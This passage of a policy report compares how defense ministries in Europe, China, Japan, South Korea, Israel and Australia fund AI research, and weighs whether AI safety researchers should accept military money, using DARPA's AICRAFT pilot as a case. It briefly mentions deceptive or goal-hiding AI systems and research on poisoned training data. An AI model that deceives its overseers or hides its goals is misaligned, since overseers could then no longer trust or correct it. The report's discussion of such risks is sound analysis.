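Here β₂ is any jump in 2014 and β₃ is any change in the yearly trend. For dual-use language, the jump was 0.0014 and the yearly trend rose by 0.0003. By 2019 the average score was therefore about 0.0014 + 5 × 0.0003 = 0.0029 higher than it would have been under the old trend. That difference is about a third of the average score over the whole period, 0.0085. The jump on its own was not significant at the 5% level. The typical project's use of openly warlike language did not rise. Among eight areas of technology, the average score for computer science language rose the most, by about 26%.

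The study can't show that the war caused these changes, because it has only 20 yearly averages and no comparison country. The EU's previous research program, Horizon 2020, also began in 2014, and researchers everywhere were taking up deep learning. If projects in Portugal, far from Russia, changed in the same way, the war would be a poor explanation.

The number of recorded conflict events in Donbas perfectly predicted the ranking of the next year's dual-use scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison covers just five pairs of years, and it is one of 32 that Gao and Ding tested, so one or two such results could easily appear by chance. They also switched to a more detailed source of conflict data in 2018, and the yearly count jumped from 184 events to 13,157.

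The other problem is that researchers may have simply given old projects military labels. Gao and Ding think Estonian research did turn toward new capabilities, because dual-use language increased while open talk of war did not. But a professor relabeling old work for a worried government may be more likely to choose "resilience" than "war", and titles and abstracts don't show whether her experiments changed. The records also leave out classified research, where the largest changes may have occurred.

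### Trustworthy to whom?

European civilian and military officials both want "trustworthy AI", but they start from different principles. The EU's best-known definition comes from an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019. The group based its guidelines on fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and equality, and required AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Its seven requirements include human oversight and technical safety, which military officials would also want. The others include fairness, privacy, and the well-being of society and the environment.

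Suppose a university builds software that identifies people carrying rifles in drone footage. Someone applying the 2019 guidelines would ask whether it mistakes farmers for fighters more often in some ethnic groups, what happens to the footage of everyone else, and how people harmed by it could complain. An army testing the same software would first want to know whether it works in rain, whether an enemy can fool it, and whether operators know when to overrule it.

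European militaries do consider the people their AI systems could harm. Britain's 2022 principles for military AI, for example, cover bias and harm as well as reliability, much like the American ones. But the laws of war, which soldiers must follow, can permit an attack that is expected to kill some civilians if the military advantage is great enough. It is hard to see how software for choosing the targets of such attacks could meet a standard based on the rights of everyone it affects.

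The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was adopted in 2024 and exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A professor with grants from both Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund could use the word "trustworthy" in both proposals, but whether the Act applies depends on how the resulting system is used. A system that detects rifles would probably have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems if police used it, but the Act would not apply if only an army did.

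## How does defense funding of AI research work in Asia, Israel and Australia?

The Chinese government has built military research into some of its leading engineering universities. Japanese universities mostly avoided defense grants for years, then applied in record numbers in 2025 and 2026. Australia's defense department paid for research on law and ethics alongside the engineering, which is unusual. The five questions asked about Europe, from who pays to what counts as safe, are useful here too.

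### China's defense universities

Military–civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Officials have since moved to a broader approach called "national strategic integration", according to IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies global conflict. A Communist Party commission set up in 2023 has tightened central control over science.

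China's National University of Defense Technology belongs to the army. Seven other universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the arms industry. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, and they also teach many civilian subjects. State-owned defense companies hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 leading universities in 2019, and three quarters of those graduates came from the Seven Sons, according to CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*.

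The Seven Sons also sell AI to the military. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET studied 338 organizations that had won AI-related military contracts. Of the 15 that won the most, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. But nearly three quarters of the 338 were newer suppliers outside this traditional group, and some were universities. These contracts are for goods and services, so they are better evidence of who supplies the military than of what professors study.

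Some Chinese work on adversarial robustness has a documented military link. In 2022, for example, researchers from Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Military Science published "FCA", a method for covering a vehicle with a pattern that fools object detectors from many angles. Their affiliations show that civilian and army researchers worked together, but not that the army asked for the method or has used it.

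Beihang researchers published a similar attack on vehicle detectors in 2021. The university has documented ties to the arms industry, but those ties alone do not show that the paper had a military purpose. A Beihang professor can study image classifiers with a civilian grant, as can a professor at Johns Hopkins, which runs a large military laboratory. A careful count would therefore separate papers with a military author or funder from papers that only come from a university with defense ties.

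The list of military laboratories is disputed. CRSI (2026), a study of American collaboration with laboratories that China designates as defense laboratories, concedes that distinguishing them from others that do defense research may be "a semantic exercise". A longer list misses less military work but includes a lot of civilian science. The House Select Committee on the CCP used a broad definition when it reported that over 700 of the roughly 1,400 Pentagon-supported papers it covered had partners linked to China's defense sector. Its report wrongly attributed several papers, so the total needs checking paper by paper.

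The word "controllable" also makes it hard to count Chinese alignment projects by their titles. China's 2019 principles for AI governance say that AI should be "safe and controllable", which sounds like the aim of alignment research. But in Chinese technology policy, the same phrase often means technology that China can run without depending on foreign suppliers. A project on controllable AI might therefore study how to stop a drone that is behaving in unintended ways, or how to build the drone with Chinese chips.

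Chinese researchers publish a lot of robustness work at international conferences, though secrecy law bars them from publishing classified results. Individual professors may be able to avoid military projects, but the Seven Sons seem very unlikely to adopt civil clauses, because the ministry that runs them is also responsible for arms production.

### How Japanese universities changed their minds

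The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, vowed in 1950 that they would never do research for military purposes, and it made a similar statement in 1967. Both statements were a response to scientists' cooperation with the government during the Second World War, according to The Japan Times (2017).

In fiscal year 2015, Japan's Ministry of Defense began to fund basic research outside its own laboratories through a program run by its Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA). The program's budget rose from ¥600 million in 2016 to ¥11 billion in 2017. In March 2017, the Science Council of Japan responded with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which upheld the two earlier vows. The council could not forbid anyone to apply, but according to Univ Journal, its statement warned that the government might interfere more in researchers' work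 and urged universities to review the ethics of such projects.

The figures below count projects by the lead researcher's institution. Those up to 2025 come from the guide for applicants published by ATLA (防衛装備庁), *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Budget, ¥ billion | University applications | University awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 5 |
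| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 (draft) | 291 | 30 |

Applications fell from 58 to 23 a year before the 2017 statement, so the statement can't explain that drop. It may well explain why universities sent in one application fewer in 2017 than in 2016, even though the budget grew eighteenfold.

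The recent rise is also hard to explain by the size of the program, since its budget grew by about a quarter between 2024 and 2026 while university applications grew more than sixfold. Financial pressure and worries about international security have softened the universities' anti-war stance, according to Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026). National universities have been losing state funding since 2004, so a defense grant may matter more to them now even if the grant has hardly changed. ATLA also added medicine to its list of topics in 2026, which probably brought in some new applicants. Defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi took the figures as proof that academics' attitude had clearly changed, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026).

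Shinshu University barred its staff from applying for defense funding until November 2025, because the military might use their results. In 2026 it won three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. 信濃毎日新聞's *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, reports these details and accuses the university's leaders of ignoring staff and students who objected.

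The editorial also blames the government for weakening the Science Council. In 2020 the prime minister refused to appoint six of the council's nominees, and in June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a state body into a special corporation. The change took effect on October 1, 2026, according to *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗. Kazuto Kato, the council's new president, promised to protect its independence, but critics think the new status makes it easier for the government to interfere. The reform can't have caused the first big jump in applications, because the 2025 deadline fell in May, before the law passed, though years of political pressure on the council might have contributed.

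### What Japan's defense grants require

On paper, ATLA gives professors more freedom than DARPA does. It sets 23 broad themes, and a committee of outside experts picks the winners on scientific merit. Possible use in military equipment is not one of the criteria. An ATLA scientist follows each project but can't change the research plan against the researcher's will. The largest awards are worth up to ¥2 billion over five years, or about $13 million at ¥150 to the dollar.

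ATLA promises that it will not restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. The lead researcher has to be a Japanese citizen, and since 2026 institutions have had to assess the security risks of projects that reach the interview stage. The researcher's employer must also consent, which gives every university a veto. As a milder check, Nagoya University asks staff who want to join an application to contact its research security office about three weeks ahead, according to its website notice *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)*.

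The first of the 23 themes is AI. According to *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマについて*, the description of the themes by ATLA (防衛装備庁), the agency wants ways to make a model's reasoning visible, defend the model against malicious or deceptive data, and help it handle conditions absent from its training. The list includes "safety and robustness" but doesn't define it. A professor could propose nearly the same project to DARPA or a civilian funder. Since researchers choose their own methods, an ATLA award may often fund work they already wanted to do.

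The published figures leave out some of the universities involved, because they count only lead institutions and ATLA can keep the names of partner institutions private. Japan also has a much larger system for "matching" civilian research to military needs. In three fields alone (energy, sensing and computing), it covers 90 projects with a combined 2026 budget of ¥129.8 billion, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) document *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）*. That is ten times ATLA's budget for basic research. Civilian ministries pay for these projects, many of them at national laboratories, and share results that the Ministry of Defense might develop further.

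Another program with possible military uses funds AI security directly. According to JST's *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立*, the program covers attacks on AI systems and misuse of them. Its advisers include professors from Kyoto and Kyushu universities. A Japanese researcher who studies poisoned training data therefore has a possible source of funding other than the Ministry of Defense, though the government chose this topic for reasons of economic security.

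Japan's defense ministry plans to start commissioning research on specific defense problems from universities in fiscal year 2027, according to しんぶん赤旗's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026). This research may be closer to weapons than the basic research the ministry already funds. "Weapons development" is the description used by しんぶん赤旗, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the plan. If the plan goes ahead, universities that accepted basic research grants because the topics were open will face a harder decision about whether to participate.

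### The KAIST boycott

KAIST, South Korea's best-known science and technology university, opened a center for defense AI in February 2018 with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to local media reports cited by Fortune (2018), the center would develop software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

In April, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized it, and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The researchers said they would not visit the university, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

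KAIST replied within hours. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" (The Engineer). The boycott was over by April 9, according to an update to the original announcement (Conn, 2018). Walsh said he had privately asked for the same assurances more than a month earlier and got them only after going public (TRT World, *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no to 'killer robots'*).

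The boycott got a public commitment from KAIST. It is less clear whether it changed any research, since Shin denied that the university had ever planned such weapons. The signatories hadn't asked KAIST to close the center, and Shin described its work as logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. The promise also depends on what "meaningful" means. Engineers might disagree, for example, about whether a drone that picks a target and gives its operator three seconds to object meets that standard.

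South Korea's arms procurement agency continues to fund specialized defense laboratories at universities. In 2024 the government hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul, where about 60 countries endorsed a nonbinding plan that includes human involvement in the use of force. The country's main AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defense or national security, much as the EU's does.

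### Israeli contracts with American universities

Israel's Ministry of Defense funds research at the country's universities through MAFAT, a directorate it runs jointly with the armed forces. MAFAT also helps run Talpiot, a program that sends selected recruits to study science at the Hebrew University before they work on military technology. Some of MAFAT's AI research is open to anyone. In 2020, for example, it published radar data and held a competition to distinguish people from animals in the data. In January 2025 the ministry created an administration for AI and autonomy to bring together work by the military, companies and universities.

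The ministry also buys research in the United States. *US Universities Rake in Millions Doing Israeli Military Research*, by Halgren and Rewegan, describes at least 70 projects at 30 or more American universities since 2009. It draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, including public records from 13 universities. Halgren and Rewegan are critics of this work, but they quote the contracts and proposals and asked researchers to respond.

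Israel pays for this research out of the American military aid, about $3.3 billion a year, that it uses to buy defense goods and services. American universities sign the contracts as sellers of "defense articles", under the same aid program that pays for Israel's F-35s. But the research is exempt from export controls if the university eventually publishes it, because it then counts as fundamental research. Congress hears only about contracts with Israel above $100 million. Until April 2026, Israel was one of ten countries that could use this kind of contract. The Pentagon then extended it to more than 50, so other foreign militaries may now be able to commission research from American professors.

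In 2017, for example, Kate Saenko of Boston University received $120,000 from the ministry for computer vision software that describes in words what is happening in a video. A few months earlier, the Israeli military had built a prototype with the same purpose, to help soldiers watch a battlefield. A second contract was for describing things a system had never seen before. At a conference in Tel Aviv during that contract, Saenko's group presented a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects. Saenko told the reporters that the paper had nothing to do with the ministry's funding, but did not say which of her papers did.

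Saenko had been publishing on video description since at least 2015, so the ministry seems to have chosen someone already working on what it wanted. The contract shows military interest in her research but is weak evidence that the money changed it.

Emilio Frazzoli, then at MIT, had a contract called "Rapidly Exploring Random Trees for Missile Guidance". He said the work was about a basic problem in robotics, how to get a robot from A to B, with "nothing specific to defense" in it. His answer is compatible with the title because the same algorithm can find a path for a missile or a vacuum cleaner. It picks random points in space, extends the nearest branch of a growing tree toward each one, and discards branches that hit an obstacle. When a branch reaches the goal, the algorithm has found a path.

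Proposals in this program sometimes mention military uses that the papers leave out. Alexander Yarin of the University of Illinois Chicago and Eyal Zussman of the Technion told the ministry that they wanted to help detect buried explosives. A later paper on nearly identical experiments listed civilian uses such as mining and named no funder, so a search of published acknowledgments alone would miss the connection. In Melbourne Briscoe's story about the US Navy, officials added the military justification later, but Yarin and Zussman wrote theirs themselves.

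Researchers can turn these contracts down. At least one, an MIT professor, canceled a proposed contract in July 2025 after a public backlash. Halgren and Rewegan report that MIT and the University of California removed information from their funding databases after student activists found the contracts.

Few of the projects they describe are safety research in any usual sense. The closest is probably Holly Yanco's project at the University of Massachusetts Lowell on how one person can supervise many robots.

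### Australia's center for trusted autonomous systems

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Australian defense department's research agency, employs its own scientists and works with universities. In 2018 the department set up a separate center, Trusted Autonomous Systems, with A$50 million over seven years. Its first members were DSTG, RMIT University and the companies BAE Systems Australia and DefendTex, according to Australian Defence Magazine. The department funded the center without a competition, according to the official record on GrantConnect.

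Companies led the center's projects and universities joined them. BAE Systems worked on ground vehicles, Thales on clearing sea mines and Boeing on surveillance, according to a summary from the Queensland Government. This gave industry much more say over which problems to work on than it has in Japan's program. The grant record lists no confidentiality terms for the center's outputs, though a company could keep its own designs private. Australia tightened its export law in 2024, with an exception for fundamental research, as American law has.

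The center's most distinctive project was an A$9 million program on law and ethics at the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra. University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) calls it the world's largest investment in the social side of military robotics. If the center provided all the money, the program used 18% of the center's original budget. The program ran from January 2019 to June 2024 (University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*).

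The fullest account of what "trusted" was supposed to mean is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a workshop report by Devitt, Gan and colleagues that DSTG published with the center. It covers five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how far they can trust it, whether its use is lawful, and how they record what it did. It also proposes a checklist and a risk matrix for project teams. The report isn't official policy, and a team could fill in the checklist without changing its design.

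Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe a project that did consider ethics in its design. Athena AI, a Brisbane company, built software that helps soldiers recognize what they must not attack, such as hospitals and people protected by the laws of war. This notion of safety includes the people who might be attacked, whom DARPA's alignment score for medics left out. But all the researchers worked for the center, the company or the University of Queensland, which the center funded. Software that reliably identifies hospitals may also make commanders more willing to strike nearby buildings.

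Lawyers who join a project at the start can influence its design more than those who review a finished product, but they are also less likely to conclude that nobody should build it. The UNSW ethics team lists the Australian and US defense departments among its partners, and UNSW says many of the team's members have security clearances. UNSW also shares a contract under DARPA's ASIMOV program with Arizona State University (Security & Defence PLuS, 2025). Military money has helped create a specialty in military AI ethics, and its researchers can now apply to more than one defense ministry for funding.

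### How the countries compare

| | Who pays | Who chooses the problems | What researchers can publish | Who can refuse | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DoD agencies, alongside the NSF | DARPA managers; professors have more say at the service offices | Fundamental research freely; other work may need approval | Universities and professors | Reliably doing what the operator intends, within the law |
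| Britain | Dstl, sometimes with civilian funders | Mostly officials | Lowest-security work, after notice to the ministry | Universities, under growing pressure | Reliability, plus principles on bias and harm |
| Germany | Mostly civilian funders; also the Cyberagentur | The agency, for its own competitions | Depends on the contract | About 70 universities have civil clauses; Bavaria bans them | Robust and secure systems |
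| France | Defense innovation agency, with the civilian ANR | Professors, within broad themes | Most results | Universities and professors | Reliability for civilian and military users |
| European Union | European Defence Fund; Horizon Europe is civilian | The Commission and member states | Depends on the project | Universities need not apply | Meaningful human control of lethal weapons; fundamental rights in civilian AI |
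| China | State, army and defense industry | Mostly the state and its companies | Unclassified work | Some professors, but hardly the Seven Sons | "Controllable" AI, in two senses |
| Japan | ATLA; civilian ministries share results | Professors, within 23 themes | All results of ATLA's grants | Universities, by withholding consent | Explainable AI that resists deception |
| South Korea | Procurement agency and arms companies | Officials and companies | Depends on the contract | Universities; foreign colleagues can apply pressure | At KAIST, meaningful human control |
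| Israel | Ministry of Defense, partly with US aid | The ministry, from researchers' proposals | Fundamental research under the US contracts | Universities and professors | Mostly performance and supervision by operators |
| Australia | Defense department, through DSTG and the center | Companies, with universities as partners | Depends on the project | Universities and professors | Responsibility, control, trust, legality and records |

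Most differences in who may take part and what they may publish come from law. Export law is why a promise to publish is so valuable to an American university, and why Israel's contracts depend on such a promise. Bavaria's ban on civil clauses and the Chinese ministry's authority over the Seven Sons also rest on law.

In Japan, the amount of defense funding on offer has affected how many academics apply for it less than one might expect. Japan's ATLA grant program is small, with a draft 2026 budget of about $86 million, less than a tenth of the US Defense Department money that American universities spent on computer science in 2024. Yet an increase in the program's budget in 2017 attracted almost nobody, and applications rose sharply only years later, when there was little extra money on offer. University finances outside the program probably mattered more. Defense funding had a clearer effect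 in Australia, where a A$9 million program on the law and ethics of military robots would probably not have existed without it.

Japanese universities refused defense funding for decades, by custom rather than by law. That custom gave way within about two years, faster than parliament could reform the council that had defended it. German civil clauses are written down, so they may take longer to disappear, but Shinshu University also had a rule, and its leaders changed it.

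None of these comparisons can show how much the money changed what researchers study. The Japanese program is a promising place to measure this, because outside experts judge applications for grants of the same type and size by the same criteria, and in 2026 they rejected 261 applications from universities. If ATLA released the scores, researchers could compare professors who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, as Howell and colleagues did with firms, and check whose research changed.

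## Should AI safety researchers take defense money?

Someone who thinks it is wrong to work for any military has a good reason to refuse the money, whatever the consequences. For other researchers, the answer depends on what would happen if they said no. The case for accepting is strongest for public research that nobody else would fund, and weakest for work that mainly gets a weapon into use sooner.

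Physicists and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether to take defense money. Alignment researchers had a new reason to argue about it in early 2026, when a company offered them engineering help funded by DARPA.

### What AICRAFT offered

AICRAFT was a "seedling", DARPA's word for a small trial that might lead to something larger. AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, ran it. The company planned to choose six researchers and lend each a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea about alignment, control or interpretability. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000. Applicants mainly had to submit a 500-word abstract by March 27. AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work.

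AE Studio reasoned that alignment researchers have more ideas than they can test, while the United States has plenty of engineers who could test them. It also hoped that successful pilots would persuade the government to spend far more on alignment. It described AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and alignment researchers. But DARPA money had supported "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" ten years earlier, though not through a program about alignment.

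No results from the six pilots seem to be public. Vaiana has since announced another government-funded round of two-week sprints at AE Studio, for researchers who want to work on one of six questions. AICRAFT accepted any testable idea, so the newer round gives researchers less choice of topic.

### The argument on LessWrong

When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong, one strongly anti-war reader objected to seeing it there at all. The reader called militaries "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to misusing AI or deliberately making it dangerous, and compared the announcement to an oil company visiting an environmental conference to recruit people for greener drilling. In this reader's view, to be good enough, an AI system aligned with an army would also need "strong and firm moral principles", such as a commitment to peace and to the law.

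A defender of the project replied that this "substitutes moral purity for causal modeling", because if alignment researchers refuse, the Pentagon will still build AI systems, only less well aligned ones. Another defense was that AICRAFT is basic research, in the same category as an NSF grant. AE Studio added that it especially wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested.

The defender too quickly dismissed the demand for moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment program had already made some progress on setting a model's values, and the critic was asking which values engineers should choose. In another online discussion, Rorvig wanted the field to recast "alignment" as moral conduct, arguing that otherwise people would keep feeling that AI safety ignores many of the problems they care about.

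### Would the military build it anyway?

If AI safety researchers refuse defense money, the military will very probably find someone else to do the work. Anthropic had a contract worth roughly $200 million with the Pentagon and wanted to limit the use of its models in autonomous weapons (Knight, *AI JOE*, 2026). After the two sides parted, OpenAI agreed to supply its technology for classified work. OpenAI said it had kept some restrictions, but a State Department official wrote that the contract allows "all lawful use" (University of Minnesota Law School, *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of some uses, but the Pentagon still had a supplier.

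A researcher's refusal to take defense money makes military AI worse only if the military can build its weapons without her and she is hard to replace. If the military needed her, her refusal would delay the weapon, and if she were easy to replace, someone else would do the same safety work just as well. Both conditions can hold, but only if the military is willing to field systems that nobody has properly aligned.

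AE Studio also argues that the military cannot do this. In its view, armies need guarantees of reliability that a deceptive or unpredictable system could never provide, so defense agencies have a strong reason to pay for alignment. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the company, has made a similar case in public. *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear war and warns against simply hoping that things stay under control.

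These two arguments are in tension. If the Pentagon won't field a system it can't trust, a shortage of alignment researchers would slow it down, which is what the anti-war reader wanted. If it will field the system regardless, refusing the money makes the result worse, but then the military isn't the demanding customer that AE Studio describes.

Recent evidence suggests that the military is not very demanding about AI safety. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy told the Defense Department to worry more about moving slowly than about imperfect alignment. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf points out that the department also halved its main office for operational testing, which she sees as a signal to adopt AI faster without the usual checks. This strengthens the case for taking part, but for an uncomfortable reason. A researcher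 who believes Khlaaf should expect the military to use her work only when it is convenient, and otherwise to go ahead without it.

AE Studio also has a financial interest in the answer. It describes its team as "independent and grant-funded" and, on the same web page, advertises itself as ready for government contracts. Its arguments could still be right, and most of them can be checked without relying on the company's word.

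### Safer weapons or more usable ones?

Critics worry that commanders will use a weapon more often if it is more reliable. Some supporters of military alignment research would agree that reliability increases use. CNAS (2026), a Washington defense think tank, expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. It treats misalignment as a danger separate from ordinary unreliability, which is a good reason to study misalignment. But if trust limits the use of these systems, research that makes them trustworthy removes that limit.

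Suppose a drone hits the wrong target in 5 of every 100 strikes, and alignment research cuts this to 2. If commanders trust the improved drone enough to order 250 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistakes is back to five, and at 400 strikes it is eight. The research still saves lives if the extra strikes replace attacks that would have hit more bystanders, such as artillery fire, but it leads to more deaths if the extra strikes would not otherwise have happened.

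Nobody can work out in advance whether the civilian benefits of a general method, such as a test for whether a model is hiding its goals, will outweigh the harm from any extra military strikes it makes possible. Most uses of such a test would probably be civilian, because hospitals, banks and software companies together run far more AI systems than armies do. A method useful only on armed drones has little civilian benefit to weigh against the extra strikes.

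Refusing defense money doesn't keep the results from the military. An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that once he publishes in an open journal, "the military can take whatever it wants", and called scientists "curiously complicit" for this reason. His point also weakens the case for accepting the money, because if an alignment researcher can do the same work with an NSF grant and publish it, soldiers will get the safer systems anyway.

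### Would the work otherwise go unfunded?

This claim matters most when the results are public. It is also the easiest for a researcher to check, because she can apply to other funders first.

AI safety researchers have more places to apply for funding than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of at most £450,000 each. A researcher whose idea fits a civilian program like this one can't truthfully say that only DARPA would fund it.

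AICRAFT had a better claim than most defense programs to be funding neglected work, because it sought ideas that no employer or grant-maker would support. A normal grant is poorly suited to an idea that needs two weeks of engineering, because writing the proposal could take longer than the experiment. DARPA has claimed more broadly that the subjects AI Forge covers are neglected, but this is harder to accept for those, like interpretability, that companies and philanthropists already fund.

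Money for American academics is getting scarcer, though, and a professor who has just lost an NSF grant may have no other offer. In that case, refusing a Navy grant could mean that a doctoral student leaves the field. Readers who oppose war might answer that some research is not worth doing on those terms, but that position means accepting that some useful safety research won't happen.

### Is basic research different?

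The AICRAFT defender wrongly said that NSF grants carry the Pentagon's 6.1 label. The defender's larger point was that anyone can use the results of basic research, and that objecting to such research would mean objecting to all alignment research.

The label doesn't reliably indicate a project's purpose, since DARPA also gave it to In the Moment, its program on battlefield triage. Research can have an obvious military use even when it is far from becoming a product.

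Mathematicians have also argued about whether to take military money. In an online discussion between Baez, McBride and Master (2021), Conor McBride brought up colleagues who say they are glad to take it because their research is completely useless. He responded, "No. And no." Jade Master added that people might believe them. Professors who say this to friends while telling the Navy that their work matters are misleading one or the other.

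Still, the argument for taking defense money has some merit, because basic research on why neural networks learn the wrong goals is much more likely to help a hospital than a contract to fix one missile's guidance software. A researcher should rely on that difference and not on the label "basic research". She could ask whether she can publish everything, whether the test problems are general, and whether a civilian funder would also want the question answered.

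### Why Benjamin Kuipers refused

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who has worked at the University of Texas and the University of Michigan, has refused military money for almost his whole career. He spent 1977–78 on a DARPA-funded postdoctoral project about cognitive maps, the mental maps people use to find their way around. He found that this work was mainly of interest to military agencies that wanted smarter cruise missiles, according to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*. He did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

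Kuipers was already opposed to war. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, prepared to go to jail if the draft board turned him down, and he became a Quaker in 1975, according to Mackenzie in *A Focus on Trust*. He doesn't condemn people who take military money, and he accepts that some of it pays for good research. He refuses all of it because, as he told Trinity News, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful", and nobody would notice his refusal if he still accepted the harmless grants.

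Kuipers wants to show younger computer scientists that they can succeed without military money, and he supervised 37 doctoral students in his own career. He doesn't claim that his refusal weakens the Pentagon's weapons, so pointing out that other researchers would do the work instead doesn't rebut his position.

Kuipers's example is less convincing as career advice. He had many other problems to work on within AI, and civilian funders who would pay for that work. College magazines are unlikely to profile people who refused military money and then had to leave research, so we can't tell from one successful career how risky the choice was.

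### Can one person's refusal add up to anything?

One researcher's refusal rarely stops a program, but a large group might be harder to replace. In the 1980s, the physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund circulated a pledge not to work on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense plan. More than 7,000 scientists signed it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The military showers universities with hundreds of millions of dollars*, which credits the pledge with damaging the plan's mystique. The government kept funding missile defense, so the pledge seems to have affected public opinion more than the research.

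Alignment researchers are a much smaller group than physicists, which makes a refusal easier to organize. It might also make their absence more noticeable, if AE Studio is right that they are scarce. But a pledge to refuse defense money would work only if the Pentagon cared about the missing expertise, and on current evidence it might buy from companies that employ their own safety teams.

### Influence from inside, and its price

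Some researchers accept defense money because they hope to change how the military thinks about AI. Unlike an outside critic who has only read about a weapon, someone in the program might see the test results and persuade an engineer to add an off switch.

Anthropic's experience shows how limited this influence can be. Even with a large contract and a product the military wanted, the company couldn't get the department to accept its two restrictions. A professor with a one-year subcontract has much less to bargain with. She may have more success influencing small technical choices that nobody at the Pentagon feels strongly about.

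The science writer John Horgan had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In 2005, he writes in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, a defense contractor paid him to suggest ways of fighting terrorism. He proposed distributing the political scientist Gene Sharp's writings on nonviolent protest. It was the only suggestion he thought would work, and the only one the contractor rejected, as "too political". Military officials do sometimes fund ideas that challenge them, though they decide which ones. DARPA itself had given Sharp a grant in 1968, which helped him write his first book on the subject.

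Defense funders can also influence the research community. DARPA (2026) expects its emphasis on security and reliability to help "steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that matter for national security. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, Rohde (2026) predicts that the University of Michigan's planned computing facility with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, will draw researchers and students toward the laboratory's questions and away from civilian ones. Her report came out before the facility could have had any such effect, and an ordinary research grant would tie a university to its funder much less closely.

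There is less evidence that defense money makes researchers reluctant to criticize the military. Gururaja, who had some military funding, co-wrote a very critical study of the Pentagon's calls for proposals. But he is only one person, and there is no record of the critical papers that researchers decide not to write. The risk is probably greatest for people who depend on one program manager to renew their only grant.

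### What AI professionals told a survey

The best survey on the subject is more than six years old and covers people at companies, not universities. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports on a survey that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed to about 4,000 AI professionals in six US cities in spring 2020. Only 160 of them, or 4%, responded. The respondents resembled the larger group in employer size, location and type of work, but they may have had different opinions about the military.

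About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with DoD funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative. Most said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research. About 40% said stronger DoD commitments on safety, or on privacy and bias, would make them more willing.

Aiken and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which each person read about one hypothetical contract and said whether they would work on it.

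| Imaginary contract | People who read it | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather with allies, for global relief | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in battle | 19 | 42% |

The last group has only 19 people, so a single answer changes its result by five percentage points. The gap between disaster relief and combat is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

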